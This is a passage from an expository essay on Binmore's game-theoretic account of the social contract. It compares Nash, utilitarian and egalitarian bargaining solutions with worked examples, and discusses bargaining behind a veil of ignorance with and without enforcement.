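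| Solution | Chosen point | Depends on the state of nature? | Depends on a comparison rate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash, *n* | the product *ae* is as large as possible, and neither person loses | yes | no |
| Weighted utilitarian, *h* | the sum *Ux*<sub>A</sub> + *Vx*<sub>E</sub> is as large as possible | no | yes |
| Egalitarian, *r* | the outcome is efficient and *Ua* = *Ve* | yes | yes |

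John Nash proposed his solution in 1950. It is not the same thing as a Nash equilibrium.

The Nash solution needs no comparison rate because it stays the same when we rescale anyone's utility. If we double all of Eve's utilities, including her payoff in the state of nature, her gain doubles at every point. The product *ae* also doubles, so it is still largest at the same point. Moving the zero of her scale changes *x*<sub>E</sub> and *s*<sub>E</sub> by the same amount, so her gain doesn't change.

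The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions generally change if we double Eve's utilities and keep *V* the same, as the choice between the orchard and the well did. The utilitarian solution doesn't depend on the state of nature, because shifting the zero of a utility scale doesn't change the ranking of weighted sums.

Binmore (1988), in *Gauthier and Nash*, concludes that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical principle, because ethical decisions require us to compare people's utils and Nash's axioms rule out such comparisons. Binmore treats the solution as a prediction about what two self-interested people would agree to, so that "the only issue is whether the result is accurate."

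The egalitarian solution is a form of Rawls's maximin principle. Moving along the efficient frontier raises one person's weighted gain and lowers the other's, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Binmore therefore describes *r* as the result of applying maximin to weighted gains over the state of nature rather than to primary goods.

### The Meeting Game

Binmore illustrates the three solutions with a game that Ślepowroński reproduces in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they can't agree on one, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2.

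| Place | Adam | Eve | Gains (*a*, *e*) | Product of gains | Sum of utilities | Sum with weights 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4, 34 | – | 36 | 108 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2, 34 | 68 | 42 | 120 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12, 32 | 384 | 50 | **134** |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15, 30 | 450 | 51 | **134** |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18, 28 | 504 | 52 | **134** |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24, 24 | 576 | 54 | **134** |
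| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30, 20 | **600** | 56 | **134** |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36, 16 | 576 | **58** | **134** |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40, 6 | 240 | 52 | 112 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42, −2 | – | 46 | 92 |

Adam would rather stay at home than go to place 1, and Eve would rather stay at home than go to place 10. If we weight their utils equally, the egalitarian solution is place 6, where each gains 24, and the utilitarian solution is place 8, where the sum is 58. The Nash solution is place 7, whatever the weights.

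Now suppose one of Eve's utils counts as much as two of Adam's, so that *U* = 1 and *V* = 2. The weighted sum is 84 at place 3 and 76 at place 8, so the utilitarian solution moves to place 3 and Eve's payoff rises from 18 to 34.

The egalitarian solution moves the other way. Adam must now gain two utils for each one that Eve gains. No single place achieves this exactly, because he gains too little at place 7 and too much at place 8. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010), which works through this case, suggests meeting at place 7 on weekdays and place 8 at weekends. The exact solution is the reverse, five days a week at place 8 and two at place 7. Adam then gains about 34.3 utils on average and Eve about 17.1, whereas she gained 24 when their utils counted equally.

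A larger weight on Eve's utility helps her under the utilitarian solution and hurts her under the egalitarian one. The utilitarian solution maximizes the weighted sum of Adam's and Eve's gains, so a larger weight makes each of her utils count for more. The egalitarian solution equalizes their weighted gains, so a larger weight means she needs fewer utils to match Adam.

Binmore usually states this in terms of social indices, which are the reciprocals of the weights. Someone with a larger index gets more under the egalitarian solution and less under the utilitarian one. Ślepowroński states the reverse, which is correct for weights but not for Binmore's indices.

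Because the utilitarian solution ignores the state of nature, it can also leave someone worse off than they would be without an agreement. If one of Adam's utils counts for more than four of Eve's, the weighted sum is largest at place 10, where Eve gets 0. She would get 2 by staying at home, so she has no reason to turn up unless someone makes her.

### Why bargainers would choose place 7

Nash derived his solution from axioms about what a bargain should look like. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires bargainers to make the same choice even if some of the options they did not choose disappear. Binmore thinks we can judge such axioms only by looking at how people actually bargain, and he relies on a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982.

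In Rubinstein's model, Adam and Eve take turns proposing a deal until one accepts the other's proposal. Suppose each round of delay shrinks both players' gains by a third. If Adam speaks first, he proposes place 8, where Eve gains 16. She could refuse and propose place 6, where she would gain 24, but the delay would reduce that to 16, so she has no reason to refuse. If Eve speaks first, she proposes place 6, where Adam gains 24. He has no reason to refuse either, because the 36 he would gain at place 8 would be worth only 24 after the delay.

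Places 6 and 8 must have the same product of gains, 576. Suppose each round of delay multiplies gains by *δ*. Eve's gain from Adam's proposal is then *δ* times her gain from her own, and Adam's gain from Eve's proposal is *δ* times his gain from his own, so the two proposals have equal products. As the rounds get shorter, *δ* approaches 1 and the proposals move together along the frontier. Two efficient points with equal products can only merge where the product is largest, at place 7.

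This result requires Adam and Eve to be equally patient. If they aren't, the more patient one has more bargaining power, and they maximize a product in which that person's gain has the larger exponent. The result also depends on how delay hurts them. If each player loses a fixed number of utils per round, bargaining leads to a weighted utilitarian solution, in which we divide each person's utils by the number he or she loses per round. Binmore considers that model a poor fit for Adam and Eve, because they start from a definite state of nature.

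He also warns that the state of nature should be what the two get while they are still arguing, rather than what they could get by leaving. Suppose Adam has a standing invitation from someone else, worth 22 to him, which he can accept only by breaking off with Eve for good. The invitation makes no difference, because place 7 gives him 34 and Eve knows he won't leave. But if his evenings at home during the argument become worth 22 instead of 4, all his gains shrink by 18, and the largest product of their gains moves to place 8. In a wage dispute, what workers live on during a strike affects the bargain in the same way, while the pay they could get elsewhere matters only if it exceeds what the bargain would give them.

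### Where the three solutions meet

Raising a person's weight shifts the utilitarian solution in that person's favor and the egalitarian solution against them. As the comparison rate gradually changes, the two solutions therefore move along the frontier in opposite directions, and at some rate they meet at the Nash solution.

To prove this, suppose the frontier is a smooth curve *e* = *f*(*a*) that gets steadily steeper as Adam gains more. Its steepness, −*f*′(*a*), is the number of utils Eve loses for each extra util Adam gets.

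At the Nash solution, *a* × *f*(*a*) is as large as possible, so its derivative is zero:

*f*(*a*) + *af*′(*a*) = 0, or −*f*′(*a*) = *e*/*a*.

At the utilitarian solution, *Ua* + *Vf*(*a*) is as large as possible, so

−*f*′(*a*) = *U*/*V*.

At the egalitarian solution, *Ua* = *Ve*, so

*e*/*a* = *U*/*V*.

If *U*/*V* equals Eve's gain divided by Adam's, *e*/*a*, at the Nash solution, the egalitarian condition holds there by construction. The steepness of the frontier at that point is also *e*/*a*, so the utilitarian condition holds too. Neither condition holds anywhere else, because moving along the frontier in Adam's favor makes the curve steeper and *e*/*a* smaller.

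The converse also holds. If the two weighted solutions coincide at some rate, then −*f*′(*a*) and *e*/*a* both equal *U*/*V* at that point, which makes it the Nash solution. So on a smooth frontier, utilitarians and egalitarians who share a comparison rate can agree only on the Nash solution.

For example, let the frontier be *e* = 12 − *a*². The product *a*(12 − *a*²) is largest when 12 − 3*a*² = 0, so the Nash solution gives Adam a gain of 2 and Eve a gain of 8, which is 4 times Adam's.

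| *U*/*V* | Utilitarian gains (Adam, Eve) | Egalitarian gains (Adam, Eve) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, 11.75 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 11 | 2.61, 5.21 |
| 4 | **2, 8** | **2, 8** |
| 6 | 3, 3 | 1.58, 9.49 |

If the frontier has corners or straight stretches, we can reach nearly the same result without calculus. Choose units so that each person gains 1 at the Nash solution, which makes their gains equal. Suppose some other feasible point had a larger sum, with gains of 1 + *p* and 1 + *q*, where *p* + *q* is positive. Moving a small fraction *t* of the way toward it would give a product of 1 + *t*(*p* + *q*) + *t*²*pq*. For small enough *t* this is more than 1, which is impossible because the Nash solution has the largest product. So no feasible point has a larger sum, although some may tie.

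The Meeting Game has ties of this kind. At place 7, Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20, so *U*/*V* is 2/3, and we can use weights of 2 and 3. Their weighted gains are then equal, since 2 × 30 = 3 × 20 = 60. (In Binmore's terms, their social indices are 3 and 2, and the ratio of Eve's index to Adam's is the slope of the line from the state of nature to the Nash solution.) The weighted sum is 134 at every place from 3 to 8, including place 7, because these six places lie on a straight line.

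A utilitarian with these weights is indifferent between places 3 and 7. If *U*/*V* is slightly above 2/3, the utilitarian solution is place 8, and if it is slightly below, the solution is place 3, which gives Adam 24 utils less. These small changes in *U*/*V* barely move the egalitarian solution.

### Harsanyi, Shapley and Yaari

The result is older than Binmore's theory. Harsanyi stated a version in 1959, and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley made it the basis of a method for solving games. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) observed that people who negotiate compare utilities both to make the total as large as possible and to share it equitably. He proposed to accept an outcome only if some set of scaling factors for the utilities makes it meet both aims.

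Shapley's method begins by imagining that people could transfer utility to one another at a fixed rate. With equal weights in the Meeting Game, Adam and Eve would go to place 8, where their gains total 52, and Adam would give Eve 10 utils so that each ended up with 26. But they can't transfer utils, and no place or mixture of places gives them both 26. With weights of 2 for Adam and 3 for Eve, the largest total weighted gain is 120. An equal split gives each a weighted gain of 60, which is 30 utils for Adam and 20 for Eve. They can get exactly that by going to place 7, without any transfer. Shapley proved that there are always weights for which the imaginary transfers are unnecessary, and with two people the outcome is the Nash solution.

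Binmore also cites *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, a 1981 article in which the economist Menahem Yaari reexamined theories of distributive justice. Rawls and Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century utilitarian economist, represent opposing sides of the moral dispute, and the work of the game theorists Shapley and Nash connects the two sides.

### Does the Nash solution lean toward utilitarianism?

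At any given comparison rate, the Nash solution lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, because they approach it from opposite sides as the rate changes. With equal weights in the numerical example, Adam gains 0.5 under the utilitarian solution, 2 under the Nash solution and 3 under the egalitarian one. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argues that the Nash solution lies closer to the utilitarian side.

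Rachmilevitch rescales both people's gains so that each person's best feasible gain is 1. A compromise solution then maximizes the average of the utilitarian objective (the sum of the gains) and the egalitarian objective (the smaller gain). On a smooth frontier, the Nash solution always lies between this compromise and the utilitarian solution.

The proof uses the fact that the Nash solution gives each person at least half of the most they could get. Suppose the compromise gives Adam more than Eve. Her gain is then the smaller one, so the compromise maximizes *a*/2 + *e*, which is largest where the frontier has a steepness of 1/2. At the utilitarian solution, which is further in Adam's direction, the steepness is 1. At the Nash solution the steepness is *e*/*a*, which is at least 1/2 because *e* is at least 1/2 and *a* is at most 1. So the Nash solution can't lie on the egalitarian side of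 the compromise.

The claim can fail without the rescaling, which amounts to adopting a comparison rate that treats Adam's best feasible gain as equal to Eve's. Suppose Adam could gain at most 1 and Eve at most 3, with a straight frontier between these extremes. On the original scales, both the utilitarian solution and the compromise give Eve everything, while the Nash solution gives each person half of their maximum.

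Rachmilevitch has another argument that does not require this rescaling. If the Nash solution gives both people equal gains, then it also maximizes the unweighted sum, provided that only one point does so. The reverse isn't always true. Suppose the frontier slopes gently from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops straight down to (1, 0). The corner at (1, 0.7) maximizes both the product and the sum, but the gains there are unequal. On smooth frontiers the reverse also holds, as the proof above implies.

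In 2023 Rachmilevitch qualified the claim, partly in response to Horace Brock's older view that the Nash solution is egalitarian because it equates the ratio of people's utilities with the ratio of their marginal utilities. Rachmilevitch considered two people dividing a pie and defined a different midpoint between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. If the two people's utilities from a share *x* are *x*<sup>*α*</sup> and *x*<sup>*β*</sup>, with different exponents between 0 and 1, the Nash solution is closer to utilitarianism when *α* + *β* is less than 1 and closer to egalitarianism when it is more than 1.

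This criterion seems somewhat arbitrary. At the midpoint, utility minus marginal utility is the same for both people, and marginal utility depends on how we measure the pie. If we count tenths of a pie instead of whole pies, marginal utilities become ten times smaller, and a problem can switch from the egalitarian side to the utilitarian side. So neither paper establishes a lean that is independent of how we measure the pie. The claim that the Nash solution lies somewhere between the other two is much more secure.

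Even this holds only for two people. Suppose three people divide a pie, and the whole pie would be worth 6 utils to Adam, 3 to Eve and 1 to a third person. With equal weights, a utilitarian gives Adam everything, and an egalitarian gives each person 2/3 of a util. The Nash solution divides the pie into thirds, so Eve gets 1 util, more than under either of the other solutions. The three solutions still agree in larger groups if we weight each person's utils by the reciprocal of their gain at the Nash solution.

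### An agreement worked out backwards

We found the weights by finding the Nash solution first, so the coincidence is not an independent argument for that solution, even though it seems to be an outcome that utilitarians and egalitarians can both endorse. In the Meeting Game, we divided 20 by 30 without asking how much Adam's interests matter compared with Eve's. Shapley was open about deriving the comparisons from the solution. The summary of a reprint of his paper, *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), describes interpersonal comparison as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" and the comparisons as implicit in the solution.

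The weights therefore change when people's bargaining positions change. Suppose again that Adam's evenings at home during the argument become worth 22 to him. The Nash solution moves to place 8, where he now gains 18 and Eve gains 16, so the rate at which the three solutions agree rises from 2/3 to 8/9. Neither person's feelings about any of the ten places have changed, so an impartial judge of how much their utils matter would have no reason to change the rate.

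Binmore himself made fun of a similar argument in 1988. In that argument, the zero of each person's utility scale is the state of nature, and the unit is chosen so that each person gains one util at the Nash solution. The Nash solution is then "fair" because everyone gains the same amount. Binmore called this "window-dressing", though he thought it sensible to try to explain comparison rates within the theory instead of assuming them from outside.

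Ten years later, in *Egalitarianism versus Utilitarianism*, Binmore (1998) drew a stronger lesson from the coincidence. He wrote that policy disputes between utilitarians and egalitarians are pointless unless they first clarify how to compare people's welfare, because there is a standard that would lead both sides to the same recommendation. He is right that they should begin there, but the existence of such a standard gives neither side a reason to adopt it. If both are convinced that Adam's and Eve's utils should count equally, the utilitarian will still choose place 8 and the egalitarian place 6, and neither will accept place 7.

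The three solutions coincide only if Adam and Eve also have equal bargaining power. If Adam is more patient than Eve, they bargain to a point where the frontier is steeper than *e*/*a*. A utilitarian would choose that point only if *U*/*V* equalled the frontier's steepness there, and an egalitarian only if *U*/*V* equalled *e*/*a*. On a smooth frontier, no single rate satisfies both conditions, so the three solutions have no common point. Binmore also needs a reason, independent of the Nash solution, for people to hold the rate that reconciles the solutions, and he looks for it in cultural evolution.

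## Bargaining behind the veil of ignorance, with and without enforcement

Before asking how evolution shapes comparison rates, we need to know how people use them. In Binmore's model, Adam and Eve bargain behind a veil of ignorance. They reach the weighted utilitarian solution if an outside power enforces the bargain, and the egalitarian solution if none does.

Binmore (1989), in *Social Contract I*, identified three difficulties in Harsanyi's use of the original position. Harsanyi assumes that the parties are symmetrical, and he needs to explain where their rate for comparing utilities comes from and why anyone is committed to the deal. Binmore looked to evolution to resolve the first two difficulties. In his view, the choice between utilitarianism and egalitarianism depends on the third.

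### Players 1 and 2

Behind the veil, Adam becomes player 1 and Eve becomes player 2. Each thinks it equally likely that player 1 is Adam and player 2 is Eve (the actual assignment) or the reverse (the swapped assignment). The players may agree on one contract, *C*, for the actual assignment and a different one, *D*, for the swapped assignment. They could agree, for instance, to plant the orchard if player 1 turns out to be Adam and to dig the well if player 1 turns out to be Eve. Harsanyi and Rawls didn't allow such contingent contracts.

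Behind Binmore's thin veil, the players forget who they are and what their personal preferences are, but they keep their empathetic preferences. They know which contracts are feasible, what Adam and Eve each want, and what empathetic preferences the other player has. The players must also forget which set of empathetic preferences belongs to whom, because if player 1 remembered that his were Adam's, he could work out that he is Adam.

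Harsanyi's thick veil also hides people's empathetic preferences, and Rawls's veil hides even more, including their society's particular circumstances. Behind either veil, people have nothing left to disagree about, so one of them can choose for everyone. Gaus (2015) describes the original position in both theories as a choice by a single individual, although Rawls began with a more strategic version. Binmore complained in 1988 that both men settled bargaining questions by appealing to an implicit "ideal observer". Behind a thin veil, however, the players may hold different comparison rates, and then they have to negotiate.

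Binmore prefers the thin veil because he wants to describe what people really do. Someone deciding whose turn it is to wash up still knows who he is and, as Ślepowroński puts it, only pretends not to.

### Two copies of the feasible set

Two weights describe each player's empathetic preferences. For player 1, being Adam under contract *C* is worth *U*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>A</sub>(*C*), and being Eve under contract *D* is worth 1 − *V*<sub>1</sub>{1 − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*D*)}. He gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the pair of contracts is worth

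½*U*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>A</sub>(*C*) + ½[1 − *V*<sub>1</sub>{1 − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*D*)}]

to player 1. For player 2, who will be Eve under *C* and Adam under *D*, it is worth

½[1 − *V*<sub>2</sub>{1 − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*C*)}] + ½*U*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>A</sub>(*D*).

Binmore turns this into an ordinary bargaining problem in four steps.

1. Take the feasible set *X*, with Adam's utility on the horizontal axis and Eve's on the vertical axis. Rescale the horizontal axis by *U*<sub>1</sub>, since player 1 will be Adam, and the vertical axis by *V*<sub>2</sub>, since player 2 will be Eve. Then add 1 − *V*<sub>2</sub> to every vertical coordinate. The result, *Y*, shows what each contract is worth to the two players in the actual assignment.
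2. Swap the axes of *X*, because player 1 will now be Eve. Rescale the horizontal axis by *V*<sub>1</sub> and the vertical axis by *U*<sub>2</sub>, and add 1 − *V*<sub>1</sub> to every horizontal coordinate. The result, *Z*, shows what each contract is worth in the swapped assignment.
3. A pair of contracts picks out a point *y* in *Y* and a point *z* in *Z*. Since the two assignments are equally likely, the players value the pair at the midpoint, *t* = ½*y* + ½*z*. The set *T* of all such midpoints contains everything they can agree on.
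4. If they don't agree, they return to the state of nature, whoever they turn out to be. Its value to them is the midpoint of its positions in *Y* and *Z*. Apply the Nash bargaining solution to *T* from that starting point.

The players have now agreed on a *C* and a *D*. But they were only pretending not to know who they were, and player 1 is actually Adam. Adam and Eve therefore live under *C*, and *D* never comes into force.

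### The enforced bargain

Suppose both players hold the same weights, so that *U*<sub>1</sub> = *U*<sub>2</sub> = *U* and *V*<sub>1</sub> = *V*<sub>2</sub> = *V*. Then *Z* is the mirror image of *Y*, so *T* is symmetrical and the Nash solution gives both players the same expected utility. Binmore later uses evolution to explain why the players' weights are the same.

That point also has the largest sum of expected utilities in *T*. If some other point (*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) had a larger sum, its mirror image (*t*<sub>2</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>) would also be in *T*. The midpoint between them would have the same larger sum and give both players equal expected utility, so both would prefer it to the Nash solution. This is impossible, because the Nash solution is efficient.

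We can now add the two players' expected utilities together:

½{*Uu*<sub>A</sub>(*C*) + *Vu*<sub>E</sub>(*C*)} + ½{*Uu*<sub>A</sub>(*D*) + *Vu*<sub>E</sub>(*D*)} + (1 − *V*).

The last term is a constant, so the total is largest when *C* and *D* each maximize *Uu*<sub>A</sub> + *Vu*<sub>E</sub>. The players therefore choose the weighted utilitarian solution, and they can use the same contract in both assignments. Binmore thus reaches Harsanyi's conclusion through bargaining instead of a single chooser.

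For example, suppose the frontier of gains is *e* = 12 − *a*², as in the previous section, both players weight the two people's utils equally, and both think the state of nature is as bad for Adam as for Eve. They then agree on the contract that gives Adam 0.5 and Eve 11.75. Each player expects the average of these, 6.125, which is more than any other contract offers.

If the players hold different weights, the outcome is a compromise with no simple description. Suppose player 1 thinks one of Adam's utils is worth four of Eve's, while player 2 still counts them equally. The contract for the actual assignment then gives Adam about 1.3 utils and Eve about 10.3. If both players had used player 1's rate, it would have given Adam 2 and Eve 8.

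All this assumes that the players will keep to what they agreed. Binmore makes this assumption explicit by inventing a philosopher-king, who is all-powerful and benevolent but has no resources and no opinions of his own. The people tell him what they have agreed on behind the veil, and he makes them do it. Even his standard for comparing Adam's utility with Eve's has to come from them. Binmore thinks a modern state is somewhat like this, since voters give a government a mandate and the government enforces the laws. He accepts that Harsanyi's argument gives the state a reason to make decisions on a utilitarian basis if we treat it as an impartial enforcer, but he thinks the argument fails once we treat officials as people with interests of their own.

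### Asking for another toss

Now suppose there is no philosopher-king to enforce the agreement. A coin toss decides who is who, and player 1 learns that he is Adam. He gains 0.5, but another toss would be worth 6.125 to him on average, so Binmore asks why he wouldn't call for one. If the second toss made him Eve, player 2 would be Adam and would want a third.

The tossing can stop only if neither player cares how the coin lands. Player 1 must get as much from being Adam under *C* as from being Eve under *D*, and player 2 must get as much from being Eve under *C* as from being Adam under *D*. In the diagram, *y* and *z* must be the same point, so *T* shrinks to the points that *Y* and *Z* have in common.

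In the example, this rules out the utilitarian contract, which gives player 1 a gain of 0.5 as Adam and player 2 a gain of 11.75 as Eve. To get the same gains with the roles swapped, player 2 would have to gain 11.75 as Adam, but Adam can never gain more than about 3.5. Among the points that *Y* and *Z* share, the Nash solution is the one where both players get 3.

| | With enforcement | Without enforcement |
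| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam's gain | 0.5 | 3 |
| Eve's gain | 11.75 | 3 |
| What each player expects behind the veil | 6.125 | 3 |

Neither player wants equality for its own sake. Behind the veil, both would prefer the enforced bargain, and without enforcement each can expect only about half as much.

To get from here to the egalitarian solution in general, Binmore needs one more step, and it seems weaker than the rest. With shared weights, the condition that neither player cares how the coin lands leads to the contract where

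*Uu*<sub>A</sub> = 1 − *V*(1 − *u*<sub>E</sub>).

This makes Adam's and Eve's levels of well-being equal in the players' eyes, whereas the egalitarian solution makes their weighted gains over the state of nature equal. The two conditions agree only if the players think Adam and Eve are equally badly off in the state of nature, as the example assumed.

Binmore derives it by applying the same reasoning to the state of nature, which is also the worst outcome on both scales in this model. If being Eve there is worth as much as being Adam, then 1 − *V* is zero, so *V* must be 1. But people don't choose the state of nature as they choose their contracts. A player who does badly there may well want another toss, but that doesn't make Adam's starting position as good as Eve's.

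So this step seems to restrict which empathetic preferences people can have, rather than which contracts they can agree on. It excludes the earlier judge with *U* = 0.8 and *V* = 0.6, who thinks the worst outcome for Eve is as good as the midpoint of Adam's scale. If two such judges bargained without enforcement, they would raise Adam to 0.5 before Eve gained anything. That is egalitarian in a sense, but it isn't Binmore's egalitarian solution.

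### Binmore's reading of Rawls

Rawls reached a similar result by changing how people choose. Suppose each player follows the maximin principle and values a pair of contracts only by whichever role would be worse for him. The players can then guarantee themselves a pair of values only if they can achieve at least those values in both assignments of roles. If people can always throw utility away, these pairs are exactly the points that *Y* and *Z* have in common. Maximin therefore leads to the same set *T*, and the same bargain, as the demand for another toss.

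Binmore rejects this approach because it conflicts with the definition of utils. In the example, a player can choose between 3 utils for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 0.5 or 11.75 utils. The gamble has an expected value of 6.125 utils, so by definition the player prefers it, but a maximin player would turn it down.

Binmore also notes that the maximin version measures gains from a strange starting point. With *V* = 0.6, Eve's starting point is two-thirds of a util below her worst possible outcome, though her worst and best outcomes are only one util apart. He takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions. His own version would have the same strange starting point if he didn't require *V* to be 1.

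According to Binmore, Rawls was mistaken to abandon orthodox decision theory and to assume, as Harsanyi did, that people are committed to the hypothetical deal. Correcting only the first mistake would have made Rawls a utilitarian, but correcting both leads back to something close to the conclusion he wanted. Binmore thinks Rawls already had the basis for this argument, because *A Theory of Justice* discusses the "strains of commitment", the difficulty people would have in living with terms that turned out badly for them. Taken to its logical extreme, this concern means that everything about the original position must be self-policing. Binmore admits that Rawls might not welcome this defense, since it denies that people have any natural duties.

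Moehler (2018) disagrees that Rawls made a technical error. On this view, Rawls kept probabilities out of the original position to protect the separateness of persons, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonal concern for everyone's interests, so choosing between the models is a question for political philosophy. This seems right about Rawls's motives. Rawls also applied maximin to primary goods, so the contradiction about utils arises in Binmore's translation of his theory rather than in the original. But Rawls would still need to explain why people behind the veil should refuse gambles they would rather take.

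Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if someone prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good to him as the second. We relied on it when we used lottery tickets to measure the value of a fig. Daskal thinks a follower of Rawls should reject the axiom, but argues that rejecting it still doesn't justify the difference principle, Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. This is plausible, because someone might refuse to risk his freedom at any odds, but most people will risk a little income for the chance of a lot more.

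The dispute over probabilities matters less in Binmore's version without enforcement. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies the social contract with evolutionary models, questions the assumption of a fair coin in his chapter *The Social Contract Naturalized*. He imagines two people who must divide a cake before a referee decides who gets which slice. One of them might favor slices of 99 percent and 1 percent if the referee likes him, but he will want equal slices if she hates him. So he can't choose rationally without some belief about what she will do.

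Harsanyi's argument requires a fair coin. If both players were certain that player 1 would be Adam, they would bargain as if there were no veil. But without enforcement, the surviving contracts are worth the same to a player whoever he turns out to be. A contract that gives him 3 as Adam and 3 as Eve is worth 3 at any odds, so Rawls could reach his conclusion without assigning probabilities or using maximin.

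### Why keep an imaginary promise?

Adam only imagined agreeing to the contract, so Eve can't even accuse him of breaking his word. Binmore cites Hume, who argued that promises make no sense until people have a convention of keeping them, and so can't be what first holds a society together.

Many defenders of contract theories accept that imaginary consent doesn't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* presents the contract as a model of justification, in which the imaginary choosers represent real people's reasons for endorsing and following certain rules. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody actually agreed to the contract. It doesn't help much with Binmore's problem, because he wants to know what people will do when following a rule requires a large sacrifice, and a person can see that a rule is justified and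 still break it.

As a motive for keeping agreements made behind the veil, Harsanyi relied on "moral commitment", and Rawls on a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions. Binmore regards both as invented means of enforcement. Two people discussing the one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma behind a veil would probably agree to play dove, but hawk would still be each player's best reply. Binmore points out that almost everyone who plays this game for money in the laboratory ends up playing hawk after about ten rounds, which would be odd if people had a reliable inner mechanism for keeping agreements. In 1988 he drew on the economist Thomas Schelling to make the related point that people can announce a commitment without actually making one.

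These arguments count against assuming perfect commitment, but they don't show that people have none. Suppose people would ask for another toss only if they were more than 6 utils worse off as one person than as the other. In our example, with equal weights, they would agree on a contract that gives Adam 2 and Eve 8, which lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian contracts. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that people do care about others outside their own families, though not always strongly. If he is right, we should expect intermediate results of this kind, with Binmore's two cases at the ends of a range.

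### Can Adam insist?

Binmore's argument also requires Adam's demand for another toss to be credible. Eve has just gained 11.75 and would expect only 6.125 from a new toss, so she will refuse. If Adam's only options are then to accept his 0.5 or to break off the agreement and get nothing, he should accept.

Seabright likewise takes Binmore's condition to mean that people who do badly must have no incentive to walk away from the social contract once they know who they are. He adds that this may help explain why slave societies were so unequal, since slaves could not walk away. But on this reading the condition is too weak to produce the egalitarian solution. In our example, Adam gets 0.5 under the utilitarian contract and nothing if he walks away, so he has no incentive to leave. The condition rules out a utilitarian contract only if the contract leaves someone worse off than the state of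 nature would, as place 10 leaves Eve in the Meeting Game.

Binmore needs Adam to have the stronger power to reopen the question. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, Sugden says Binmore added this right to demand a rerun to the theories of Harsanyi and Rawls.

Ślepowroński's account of the theory suggests where the right might come from. Binmore distinguishes the game of life, whose rules are facts such as the laws of physics and the available technology, from the game of morals, which people play between rounds of the game of life. In the game of morals, they can appeal to the original position to decide which equilibrium to play next. If Adam dislikes today's result, he can appeal again tomorrow.

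But nobody has to obey the rules of the game of morals, so Eve will go along with a new appeal only if that is the custom. A different custom, under which the first toss settles the matter, could be just as stable. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain a utilitarian contract from which both of them gain. Binmore insists that a procedure for choosing an equilibrium must be as self-policing as the equilibrium itself, which seems fair, but a custom of tossing only once could meet that requirement. So the absence of an outside enforcer doesn't produce egalitarianism by itself. Binmore also has to assume that people can always reopen the question. That is plausible for housemates, who can argue about the washing up every evening, but less plausible where the winners can simply refuse to talk.

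Another difficulty is that Binmore counts strong peer pressure as outside enforcement. He says the fear of mockery or ostracism is especially good at making people keep agreements. By his own account, if our ancestors had strong peer pressure, their fairness norms should have been utilitarian. Yet his lecture describes foraging bands that first laugh at offenders, then refuse to speak to them, and finally expel them. If a band can do this to someone who hoards meat, it could presumably do the same to someone who keeps asking for another toss. Binmore replies that nothing sophisticated was available when our ancestors first acquired a sense of fairness. His argument therefore depends on bands having been able to police their food sharing but not the procedure that decided the shares.

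### Two people who know everything

Because the model has only two people, the demand for another toss looks more powerful than it might be in a larger group. If Adam complains, Eve has no one to support her. With three people there are six ways to assign the roles, and two people who like the result can join forces against the third. They could enforce the first toss without a philosopher-king. Binmore leaves coalitions out, so we can't use his model to work out when this would happen.

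He also acknowledges how much the players have to know. If they held different beliefs about the contracts or about anyone's preferences, they couldn't construct *T*, let alone agree on a point in it.

Knowing each other's empathetic preferences is probably the hardest part, because players can gain by lying about their weights. Suppose both players really count Adam's and Eve's utils equally, and a philosopher-king will enforce the bargain. If both are honest, each expects 6.125. If player 1 instead persuades player 2 that he values one of Adam's utils as much as four of Eve's, they will agree on the compromise contracts described earlier. By the players' true weights, those contracts are worth about 6.37 to player 1 and only about 5.51 to player 2.

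## Empathy equilibrium and the evolution of a common comparison rate

In the last example of the previous section, player 1 did better by exaggerating how much he valued being Adam. Binmore uses such lies to work out which comparison rates can last. If someone would gain by pretending to have certain empathetic preferences, people who really have them will also do well, and others will tend to copy them. So a common rate can last only if nobody would gain by pretending to hold a different one.

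### How empathetic preferences spread

Binmore thinks people get their empathetic preferences from their upbringing. Children watch the people around them settle who washes how many dishes, and they copy what they see without recognizing the original position in it. Some unconscious process then turns the behavior they have copied into preferences that they can apply to new cases. (He thinks kinship supplied the first rates, for dealings between relatives, but rates for strangers have to come from culture.)

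He doesn't model this learning in detail. Instead, he treats a set of empathetic preferences, together with a way of bargaining, as a meme, which is Richard Dawkins's name for the cultural equivalent of a gene. Memes pass from head to head much as a cold does. Suppose everyone carries the normal meme, N, until a variant, M, appears. Binmore's mechanism then works as follows:

1. Player 1 carries M and player 2 carries N. They know each other's empathetic preferences. They bargain behind the veil of ignorance and adjust their strategies until neither can do better by changing.
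2. Binmore assumes that this process leads to the Nash bargaining solution of the set *T*, which we now construct from two different sets of preferences.
3. Onlookers see what each player gets. Almost all of them carry N, so they judge the two shares by N's comparison rate.
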